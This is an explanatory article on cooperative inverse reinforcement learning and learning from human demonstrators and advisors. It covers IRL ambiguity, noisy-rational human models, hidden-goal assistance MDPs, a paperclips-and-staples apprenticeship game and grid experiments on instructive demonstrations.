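# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human demonstrators and advisors

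## Rewards, demonstrations and advice: the background

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards the same goal, which only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game in which both players receive the same reward. An older line of research, including Jeffery Clouse's landmark dissertation of the 1990s, studies machines that learn by trial and error while a more competent advisor makes suggestions or, on request, picks an action for them.

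Both lines of research respond to a practical difficulty: people can often do a task well without being able to write down what doing it well consists of. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng considered themselves competent drivers but did not believe they could specify this trade-off with any confidence.

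### Acting in steps

For example, suppose an office robot has to bring one cup of coffee. The task has two states, "not delivered" and "delivered", and ends when the coffee is delivered. In the first state the robot can fetch or wait. Fetching succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the robot finds the machine busy and comes back with nothing. A delivery earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0.

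This is a Markov decision process (MDP) with one number missing. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s,a), a reward function R(s,a), a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so how often the machine has been busy before does not matter.

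A policy π is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state, or with what probability. Its value is the discounted reward it earns on average:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π ]

The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the value V of the policy "always fetch" satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is 0.976. A robot that idles for one step and then fetches earns 0.9 × 0.976 = 0.878, so the optimal policy here is to fetch at once.

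### Belief, and the price of not knowing

Now suppose that the machine is never busy, but the person wants either coffee or tea and the robot cannot tell which. The robot earns 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one, and either delivery ends the errand. The person's preference is part of the state, and the robot cannot observe it, so the problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) defines a POMDP as an MDP plus a set of observations and the probability of each observation given the last action and the current state.

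The agent keeps a belief in place of the state. This belief is a probability distribution over what the agent does not know, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for "coffee" and "tea", then sees a used coffee mug on the desk. If coffee drinkers leave one out on 90% of mornings and tea drinkers on 30%, the probability of "coffee" rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

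The unseen part of this example stays fixed throughout the errand. *A Comparative Tutorial of Bayesian Sequential Design and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this kind of POMDP, in which a parameter θ is drawn at random at the start of each episode and the belief is the distribution of θ given the history. CIRL has the same structure, where θ determines the true reward function.

Treating beliefs as states turns a POMDP back into an MDP, which lets us calculate the value of information. Suppose the robot has a third action, asking, which takes one step and always gets a true answer. Fetching coffee now is worth 0.75, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot should ask. The same calculation, with no separate bonus for curiosity, shows that it should ask whenever the likelier drink has a probability below 0.9.

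Regret is the reward lost in comparison with a reference policy, so its value depends on the reference chosen. Fetching coffee straight away has a regret of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 against a robot that already knows the drink, but only 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15 against the best policy available to a robot with the same belief. Asking first has a regret of 0.1 against the first reference and zero against the second. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) measures regret against an agent that knows the state, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly compare a robot with one that knows θ. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2012) measures regret against the best policy from the same belief.

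When the learner must also discover how the environment works, it is usually compared with the optimal policy for the true MDP. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds up the learner's losses relative to that policy over many episodes. This setting is fairly forgiving because every episode starts afresh, whereas a single mistake can be irreversible without restarts.

### Copying, inferring, taking advice

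A person who knows how to get coffee can help the robot by giving it actions to copy, evidence about what is worth doing, or advice while it tries things out itself.

| | Who knows the reward | Who acts | When the help arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The demonstrator, if anyone; the learner does without it | The demonstrator, then the learner alone | Usually before the learner acts |
| Reward inference | The demonstrator; the learner estimates it | The demonstrator, then the learner, which plans for its estimate | In the classic form, before the learner acts |
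| Advice | Usually the learner too, which receives rewards as it goes | The learner, with an advisor who suggests or takes single steps | During the learner's own trial and error |

Plain imitation fits a function from situations to actions. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, give the example of ALVINN, a 1980s driving system that used a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units to map camera images to driving actions. They also note that demonstrations cannot cover every situation, so the learner ends up in states where it never saw the expert act. A learner with an estimate of the reward can still plan in such a state.

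Osa and colleagues explain that a learner which already receives rewards can still need a person's help because exploration can take too long. A robot that earns nothing until the cup is on the desk may wander the building for a long time before its first success, and a single hint to head towards the kitchen saves most of that time. Najar and Chetouani's survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) sorts such help into types, including guidance about what to do and feedback on what the learner has done. Their definition, which *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quotes, restricts advice to signals that a teacher can give without carrying out the task. This definition is too narrow for the line of work that includes Clouse's, where the advisor may also choose the learner's action for a step. "Advisor" here covers both roles.

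Some methods fit more than one row. In *Learning from demonstration*, for example, Schaal (1997) used a demonstration as a starting point for trial and error, and his robot arm learned to balance a pole in a single trial after a 30-second human demonstration.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its ambiguity

Ordinary reinforcement learning learns behaviour from a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. They identified a difficulty they call degeneracy, which is that the same behaviour is optimal for a large set of reward functions.

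Their test for membership in that set is short enough to state. Let the reward depend on the state alone, and relabel the actions so that the expert takes action 1 everywhere. Write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, Pₐ for the matrix under another action a, I for the identity matrix and R for the list of rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* retells the result, the expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

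(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the expert's policy, so the inequality requires that no other action leads, on average, to a better next state than action 1 does. If R is zero in every state, the left side is zero and the inequality holds whatever the expert did. Any other constant reward also satisfies it, because each row of P₁ and of Pₐ sums to 1 and the constant cancels. Doubling a reward that satisfies the inequality gives another that does.

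These trivial cases are only the edge of the set. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an explicit recipe for all of it in tasks of fixed length. In the discounted setting the recipe comes to this: pick any number V(s) for each state and any penalty A(s,a) ≥ 0 for each action the expert avoids, with A = 0 for the actions the expert takes, and let

R(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) − A(s,a).

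Under this reward, the expert's actions have value V(s) and all other actions have value V(s) − A(s,a), which is never greater than V(s). The expert is therefore optimal for every choice of V and A.

The ambiguity causes problems when circumstances change. Suppose someone walks to the kitchen every morning, and a robot can't tell whether they go for the coffee or for the view from the window. While the coffee machine stays in the kitchen, the robot can guess wrong and still go to the right place. If the office moves the machine downstairs, a robot that guessed wrong will go to the wrong floor.

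More data of the same kind would not settle the question, because even exact knowledge of the expert's policy leaves the reward undetermined, as *Reward Compatibility* (2025) and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* both point out. Ng and Russell chose the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from other policies, with a penalty on large rewards. This rules out the zero function but adds no evidence about which of the remaining candidates is true. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) normalises rewards, mainly to fix the scale, by admitting only non-negative ones that sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. This also rules out the zero function, but it still allows a uniform reward, under which all behaviour is equally good.

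One can also keep a belief over the whole set instead of choosing one member. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret the older constraints this way, as describing what a machine should believe about θ if the human acts as an expert.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward altogether, at the price of an assumption. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with every feature between 0 and 1 and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The weights w are unknown. The value of a policy is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average, its "feature expectations". Writing μ_E for the expert's list,

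|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖,

with ‖·‖ for ordinary Euclidean length. A learner whose totals lie within ε of the expert's is within ε of the expert's reward, for every admissible w at once.

Suppose there are two features, "coffee delivered" and "walked through a meeting", and the expert's totals are (0.90, 0.30) while the learner's are (0.85, 0.34). The distance between them is 0.064, so the learner loses at most that much. If the true weights are 0.7 and −0.3, the actual loss is 0.035 + 0.012 = 0.047.

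To find such a policy, the algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when the widest margin has shrunk to ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then matches the expert to within ε. In such a mixture, the machine picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than k. They also prove that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrated runs suffice for success with probability 1 − δ. For k = 2, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 175,000 runs. This number is sufficient in the worst case and is not an estimate of what a typical task needs.

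This guarantee is relative to the demonstrator's own policy, so a learner trained on a clumsy expert can be clumsy too. Abbeel and Ng state that the weights the algorithm finds are not necessarily the true ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover how well the learner would do after the coffee machine has moved.

### People who choose well most of the time

If the machine assumes a perfect demonstrator, one slip is enough to rule out the true reward for good. The common remedy is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, human, who takes better actions more often without always taking the best:

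P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q_θ(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q_θ(s,a′)), where the sum runs over all actions a′.

Q_θ is the action value under the reward that θ picks out. The number β sets how reliable the person is: at β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action takes all the probability. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write λ for it.)

If coffee is worth 1 and tea 0 to a coffee lover, she takes coffee with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3. For a given β, the probability depends only on the gap between the two values. If coffee is worth only 0.2 more than tea, the probability at β = 1 falls to 0.55.

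A robot can also use the formula in reverse, to infer a person's values from their behaviour. Suppose it starts out thinking the person is equally likely to be a coffee lover or a tea lover with the values reversed. If it assumes β = 1, its probability for "coffee lover" rises to 0.73 after the person chooses one cup of coffee and to 0.88 after a second, then falls back to 0.73 if they choose tea on the third morning. If it assumes β = 3, the probability rises to 0.95 after the first cup. The assumed β determines how strongly each action counts as evidence, so a robot that overestimates people's reliability will become confident too soon.

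Noise also removes some of the ambiguity. A reward of zero everywhere now implies a coin toss each morning, so three coffees in a row have a probability of 0.125, against 0.39 for the coffee lover. The choices also show how strong the preference is. Over a hundred mornings, 73 coffees and 55 coffees point to different values, whereas a flawless optimiser would take coffee every time in either case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar observation about large λ, where many values of θ lead to the same best path.

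Some ambiguity about the rewards remains. Doubling all rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a person has a weak preference or chooses unreliably. For the closely related maximum-entropy model, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a given policy. It resembles the formula for perfect experts, but with the logarithm of the action's probability in place of the arbitrary penalty A. How often the person takes each action therefore determines the penalties, but V can still be any function.

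This model is closely related to feature matching. Many distributions over behaviour share the expert's feature totals, and Osa and colleagues show that the most random one gives each outcome a probability proportional to exp(w·φ). Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a version of this idea for step-by-step decisions the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

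Hadfield-Menell and colleagues classify the noisy human as a variant of the expert demonstrator, because both act as if no one is learning from them. A person who knows that the robot is watching might exaggerate her reach for the coffee to show that she wants it.

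## The game in which human and machine share a reward

A simple way to build a helpful machine with inverse reinforcement learning is to have it watch a person, infer the reward function behind their behaviour, and then maximise that function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in this approach.

The first flaw in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is that the machine adopts the person's reward as its own. Someone who heads for the kitchen every morning probably wants coffee, and a robot that adopts this desire will try to get coffee for itself. In an interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described a robot that learns from someone's morning routine and then washes its own face. A useful robot would make the coffee while the person washes their face. This flaw is easy to fix by giving the machine one permanent objective, to earn reward for the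 human, which it gets better at as it learns what the human's reward is.

The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person being watched does the task efficiently. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, point out the backup supplies and show what to do when someone has left the pot on the heating plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a bad first cup under supervision. Plain IRL doesn't allow for any of this, and it would wrongly count a detour to show the robot the supply cupboard as evidence that the person likes being at the cupboard.

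### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the whole interaction as a game. With the superscripts H and R for human and robot, a CIRL game consists of:

- a set S of world states;
- two sets of actions, A^H for the human and A^R for the machine;
- transition probabilities T(s′|s, a^H, a^R), which depend on both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that gives the reward for each of them;
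- a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over the starting state and the parameter;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The parameter can be anything that specifies the goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a coding assistant, for which the parameter could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. The paper works with about 10^400 possible parameters, while most earlier studies had around ten or fewer.

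Before the first step, chance draws a starting state and a θ from the prior, and only the human sees θ. In each step, both players observe the current state and choose their actions at the same time. Both then receive the reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) and see what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. A pair of policies is optimal if it maximises

E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ],

where the average runs over the prior as well as over the chances of the game.

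"Receive" is slightly misleading here. The machine's policy takes only past states and actions as input, so the machine earns rewards without observing them. If it could observe them, the reward from a single cup of coffee would often reveal θ.

Both players know the prior, and both see the state and each other's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which studies a version where the two take turns, points out what follows from a known prior: either player can compute the machine's belief under any particular human policy. The human can therefore keep track of what the machine thinks she wants, and choose her next action accordingly. The belief comes from Bayes' rule:

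b(θ | history) ∝ P₀(s₀, θ) × Π π^H(a_t^H | history before t, s_t, θ).

The formula contains π^H, the human's policy, which the game's definition does not specify. The machine has to know or assume this policy, and two machines with the same prior can draw opposite conclusions from the same action if they assume different policies.

### What sharing a reward does and does not achieve

Suppose an office worker wants either coffee or tea, with equal probability, and a robot is about to fetch one of them. Her mug is on the left of her desk. Before the robot sets off, she can leave the mug there or move it to the right. The drink she wants gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Moving the mug takes effort, which subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The discount factor γ is 1. The mug is her only means of communicating with the robot.

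| Her rule | The robot's rule | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the mug for coffee, move it for tea | Left: coffee. Right: tea | 0.95 |
| Leave the mug for tea, move it for coffee | Left: tea. Right: coffee | 0.95 |
| Always leave the mug | Always coffee | 0.50 |
| Leave the mug for coffee, move it for tea | Left: tea. Right: coffee | −0.05 |

The reward function has no term for teaching or learning. In the first row, a worker who wants tea moves her mug because this raises her reward from 0 to 0.9, and the robot watches the mug because it receives the same reward. If moving the mug reduced the reward by more than 1, the best pair would be the one in the third row, where she doesn't teach. Likewise, the robot in the earlier coffee-or-tea example asked a question only when the answer was worth the delay. The same reasoning underlies the off-switch game, where a machine that is unsure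 of θ can gain by letting a person switch it off.

However, a shared reward doesn't guarantee that two independent players will find a good pair of policies. In the third row, neither player can do better by changing alone, because the robot ignores the mug and the human never moves it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a pair of mutual best responses a pedagogic equilibrium and proves that it need not be the best pair available. In his example, a demonstrator has several equally good routes across a map without lava. Her choice among them could signal whether she likes or dislikes lava, which the robot will meet later. If she picks at random and the robot reads nothing into her choice, neither has a reason to change.

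The fourth row is worse, even though each player follows half of an optimal pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore distinguish between finding an optimal pair and "solving" the game. An optimal pair is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ. Computing one reduces to solving a POMDP, but a real person has not agreed to follow the result.

In an AXRP interview with Hadfield-Menell, Daniel Filan noted that if the human has a keyboard, one equilibrium is for her to type out her reward function and sit back. Hadfield-Menell replied that such codes can carry a lot of information but break easily, and that with many of them a small mismatch could leave the machine minimising the person's reward. He called choosing the code a "preference specification specification problem". A person who simply does what she wants conveys less information, but the robot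 can interpret her without a prior agreement, and her small mistakes tend to do little damage.

### An older model with a fixed human

Well before 2016, researchers were studying machines that help a person without knowing the person's goal. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues define the hidden-goal MDP, in which a person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and an assistant sees the state and the person's actions but not the goal. The two take turns, the assistant may do nothing on its turn, and all rewards are the person's. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had already presented the central idea as an "assistant POMDP" in a 2007 conference paper with the same title. The term "hidden-goal MDP" appears in Fern and Tadepalli's 2010 paper *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. *AssistanceZero* credits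 both this line of work and the CIRL paper with introducing assistance games.

Fern and colleagues also distinguish helping from imitating. They compare the assistant to a secretary who learns the boss's habits to help the boss rather than take over the job.

The main difference from CIRL is that the person's policy π is a fixed part of the hidden-goal MDP. The policy can be bad, but it depends only on the state and the goal. Fern and colleagues describe the person as "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant". In the office example, π would describe what the worker does with her mug when no robot is around. If she always leaves it where it is, the best possible assistant averages 0.5. A modeller could include the habit of moving the mug in π, and the assistant would then average 0.95. But the model couldn't explain why she took up the habit, or predict that she would drop it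 if the robot stopped looking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of CIRL in which θ encodes a goal state. This slightly understates the generality of the older model, because Fern and colleagues let the goal affect rewards in any way and also let it affect transitions, which θ cannot do in a CIRL game.

Fern and colleagues prove that the assistant's problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the human's behavior is fixed and the outcome of every action is certain. This means the problem is at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Their proof relies on a contrived case in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing until it is too late for the assistant to help.

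They get much better results for a restricted version in which the person is competent, accepts any useful help and can ignore the rest at no cost. Before each of her actions, the assistant prepares one action for her and earns a bonus of 1 if it suits her goal. A simple strategy is to prepare the action most likely to be useful. On average, the number of bonuses this strategy misses compared with an assistant that knows the goal is at most the entropy of the goal distribution in bits, because every miss rules out at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely folders, the bound is three misses, however long the task.

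Fern and colleagues tested more general versions of this approach with human subjects in two game-like environments and on a real folder-navigation task, and found that the assistants substantially reduced the users' effort. They assume that the assistant can work out how to reach each goal on its own. Where it can't, they suggest using the person's actions to guide its exploration, and cite a 1992 paper by Clouse and Utgoff from the literature on advice.

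### Teachers and employees

Research on optimal teaching looks for the examples that train a learner most efficiently. Learning is the objective there, whereas in CIRL it is a by-product of maximising reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss a 2012 method by Cakmak and Lopes, in which a teacher chooses the starting points for expert demonstrations to minimise the learner's uncertainty about the reward. A teacher with that objective would move the mug however much effort it took, and would teach the robot which kind of milk she prefers even in an office that has no milk. Neither would be worth doing in a CIRL game, because information has value there only if it improves the players' later actions.

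In economics, principal–agent theory studies how an employer, the principal, can design incentives for an employee, the agent, who has interests of their own. Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B" collects cases in which this goes wrong. Hadfield-Menell cites another example from the economists Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, in which a garage that pays its mechanics per completed repair encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones. In CIRL, by contrast, the two players have no conflict of interest, and the only difficulty is that the machine lacks information about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if we could characterise the correct reward function, we could program it into the machine.

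Some of the economics still applies. Contracts leave gaps because nobody foresees every circumstance and careful drafting is expensive, and people who write reward functions face both problems. Other gaps arise because one party hides something from the other, and Hadfield-Menell finds that these have no ready counterpart in a game between one person and one machine. He also notes that machines are at a disadvantage because human employees use common sense to fill the gaps in a contract.

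CIRL assumes that designers can give a machine the human's reward as its payoff. It analyses how such a machine should behave, but not how to build one.

### The assumptions, and who relaxes them

The game assumes that θ, which determines the shared reward, never changes. Hadfield-Menell told the AXRP podcast that how plausible this is depends on what θ represents. If it represents what would be good for the person overall, it may well be constant, but she may not know it. If it represents how she feels today, she knows it, but it will be different tomorrow.

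In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the preference change every round, as long as the sequence doesn't depend on what the players do. Each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both see the resulting reward. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight, one mapping preferences to human actions and the other mapping human actions to the assistant's responses. Their efficient algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the benchmark's reward, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round over many rounds. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would contradict a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

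This limit applies even to a single planner who controls both players, so the players' separation does not cause it. Separation does affect the bound on the shortfall, which over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4) for two separate learners and as √T if they start with a shared codebook. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds after 10,000 rounds are 1,000 and 100, respectively. The human also has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which is a lot to ask of an ordinary user.

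**The game has only one human.** *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different rewards. In its main example, each person first demonstrates her preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then maximises the sum of everyone's rewards. The players no longer share a single reward, so a person may gain by misleading the robot. Someone who mildly prefers tea could act as if coffee were unbearable. The paper examines how far the reward people lose by choosing badly during the demonstration discourages this. According to Hadfield-Menell's summary, if people's own choices account for a large enough share of their reward, the robot can avoid several negative results from voting theory.

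The game assumes that the human knows the reward parameter θ. On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell gave the counterexample of an alien who has never tried tea or coffee, so its first choice is little evidence of what it likes. He and his co-authors model such cases as an "assistive multi-armed bandit", in which the human learns the value of each option by trying it. In one version, the robot decides in each round whether to choose an option itself or let the human choose. It learns to try the options evenly at first so that the human can find out what she likes, then to watch what she chooses, and finally to pick her apparent favourite itself. If the robot assumes that she knew her preferences from the start, it skips the first phase.

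A person may also know what she wants and still choose badly. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) adds a second hidden parameter for her biases and has the assistant give her advice. Like Fern and colleagues, it treats the person as part of the environment and uses a model to predict how she will respond to the advice.

**The prior is correct.** Moderate errors in the prior do little lasting harm. Suppose the robot should start with a probability of 1/2 for "coffee" but starts with 1/3. After two observations that are each four times as likely from a coffee drinker, its probability is 0.89, compared with 0.94 under the correct prior. But if the worker wants hot chocolate and Θ contains only coffee and tea, no amount of evidence will help. Hadfield-Menell considers missing features the more important problem in practice. His example is a social network that measures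 how much people use the site but not how much they regret it. In his dissertation, he shows that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely.

Two of the models above rely less on the prior. In a variant of Fern and colleagues' simple strategy, the assistant needs a list of possible goals but not their probabilities, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' assistant can learn without a prior because it sees the reward after every round, unlike the machine in the original game.

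All of these variants still assume that people have a reward function to be learned. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether she has one. A CIRL machine can represent only the first kind. If a person's values don't take the form of a reward function, the machine will still settle on the members of Θ that best fit her behaviour, and nothing in its belief will show that they are all wrong.

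## Why expert demonstrations are not the best teaching

A person can do a task perfectly and still teach it badly, even when she has a reward function that a machine could learn. The office worker who never moves her mug saves herself some effort, but the robot can't tell whether she wants coffee or tea. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that demonstrators act as she does, but a person who shares a reward with the robot can have good reason to act differently.

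### The apprenticeship game

In apprenticeship learning, a machine watches someone do a task and later does it alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a CIRL game with a learning phase, in which the human and the machine take turns acting, and a deployment phase, in which the machine acts alone. Rewards count in both phases, so the value of a demonstration is the reward it earns directly plus any reward the machine later earns because of it.

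The deployment phase is easier to analyse because the human has stopped acting and the machine never observes its rewards, so it can't learn anything more about θ, even by exploring or asking. Its final belief summarises everything useful in the history, and its best policy is the one with the highest average reward under that belief. If the reward is linear in θ, as a weighted sum of features is, this average equals the reward at the mean of θ, so the machine acts as if θ were equal to that mean.

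The machine's estimate of the reward depends on how it interprets the learning phase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an expert demonstrator as someone who takes the action with the highest immediate reward on her turn, whatever its effect on the machine's belief. If the human behaves this way, a Bayesian version of IRL computes the correct belief by applying Bayes' rule with the expert's policy. The machine's best response to an expert is therefore to run IRL during the learning phase and then maximise reward under its mean estimate.

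Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove with a small example that an expert demonstration is not always the human's best response to a machine that runs IRL.

### Paperclips and staples

In one game, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and makes either two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, regardless of when it is made. Only the person knows θ, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

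If the robot's mean estimate of θ is m, then on average 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 50 of each item are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 90m. The robot should make 50 of each when m is between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise 90 of the item it expects to be worth more. Its choice depends on the mean, not the most likely value. Suppose it gives θ = 0.4 a probability of 60% and θ = 0.9 a probability of 40%. Staples would be worth more at the more likely value, but the mean is 0.6, so 90 paperclips are worth 54 on average and 90 staples are worth 36.

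An expert makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips whenever it is above. At exactly 1/2 her three options are equally good, and this is the only value at which she might make one of each. A robot that expects an expert therefore follows a simple rule:

- After two staples, it knows that θ is below 1/2, estimates a mean of 1/4 and makes 90 staples.
- After two paperclips, it estimates a mean of 3/4 and makes 90 paperclips.
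- After one of each, it concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each, because these are worth 50 and 90 of either item only 45.

Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so that the person has a very slight preference for staples.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
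| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

When the expert makes two staples, she and the robot earn a total reward of 46.92. If she makes one staple and one paperclip instead, her own items earn 0.02 less, but the robot earns 4.10 more, for a total of 51.00.

Making two staples leads to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ) = 51 for any θ. This is more than 92(1 − θ) when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446) and more than 92θ when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554), so she should make one of each when θ is between these two values.

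The robot has no reason to change its rule in response. If it learns how she now behaves, it can infer that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 when she makes one of each, and the mean is still 1/2. When she makes two staples, the mean of θ is now about 0.22, which still favours making 90 staples. Each player's policy is a best response to the other's, so the pair is in equilibrium.

With an expert demonstrator, the average reward over all values of θ is 69. In the equilibrium it is 92 − 2091/92, or about 69.27. This 0.4% gain comes entirely from the 11% of cases inside the band, where the gain averages 2.5 and reaches 5 at the centre. If the robot knew θ from the start, the average would be 69.28, so a person with only three possible actions does nearly as well as she would by announcing θ outright.

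The proof shows only that some games of this kind exist, not how much an expert demonstration loses in a typical task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that designers of apprenticeship systems should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour, because the users gain by doing so.

### The 2016 grid experiment

For realistic problems, working out the human's best response by checking every case takes too long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an approximation for rewards that are weighted sums of features. A robot that assumes an expert and matches features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, will try to reproduce the feature totals it has seen. The demonstrator therefore calculates φ_θ, the average totals that the robot would expect from someone whose reward parameter is θ. She then chooses the path τ that maximises

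θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here θ·φ(τ) is the reward she earns along the path, and the squared distance is a rough measure of how badly the path would mislead the robot. The number η sets how much reward she will give up to teach.

They tested this on a grid map. A demonstrator steers the robot for the first half of the available steps, then the robot starts from a random cell and steers itself. The reward has either 3 or 10 features, each centred on one point of the map. The robot knows where these points are but not the features' weights, which it infers with maximum-entropy IRL.

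On one map with two areas of high reward, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where the maximum is. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas, and the robot's estimate of the reward is much closer to the truth as a result.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeated the comparison for 500 randomly sampled reward functions, using the same ones for both demonstrators. They measured the robot's regret relative to a robot that knows θ, the distance between the inferred and true rewards, and the difference between the paths that each makes likely. The instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures with both 3 and 10 features (F > 962 each time, p < 0.0001). The advantage was larger with 3 features on the two measures other than regret, presumably because three weights are easier to teach than ten.

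They then varied β, which sets how reliable the robot assumes the human to be. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing from any path, and at very high β the demonstrator cannot show the robot which of several reward functions with the same best path is correct. At intermediate values she can convey more because the robot allows for some suboptimal choices.

In these experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated both kinds of demonstrator instead of using people, and designed the instructive one around the robot's own learning method. The results therefore show that a teacher who knows exactly how the learner works can do better than an expert, but they do not show that real users teach this way.

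### How people demonstrate when they teach

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about real users in *Showing versus Doing*, first presented at a conference in 2016. They asked some participants to do a task and others to demonstrate it to someone else.

In one model of teaching, the learner assumes that the demonstrator is an expert. The teacher predicts what this learner would conclude from each possible demonstration and favours those that lead to the right answer. For the concept "even numbers", the examples 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally likely if someone draws even numbers at random. But a learner who sees the first set may conclude that the concept is "the number 2", so the teacher favours the second.

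In one experiment, 59 online participants moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, approaching from one direction distinguished the goal more clearly from the other two. Participants whose bonus depended on a partner took that approach on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. Reaching the goal already revealed where it was, so the clearer route was not strictly necessary.

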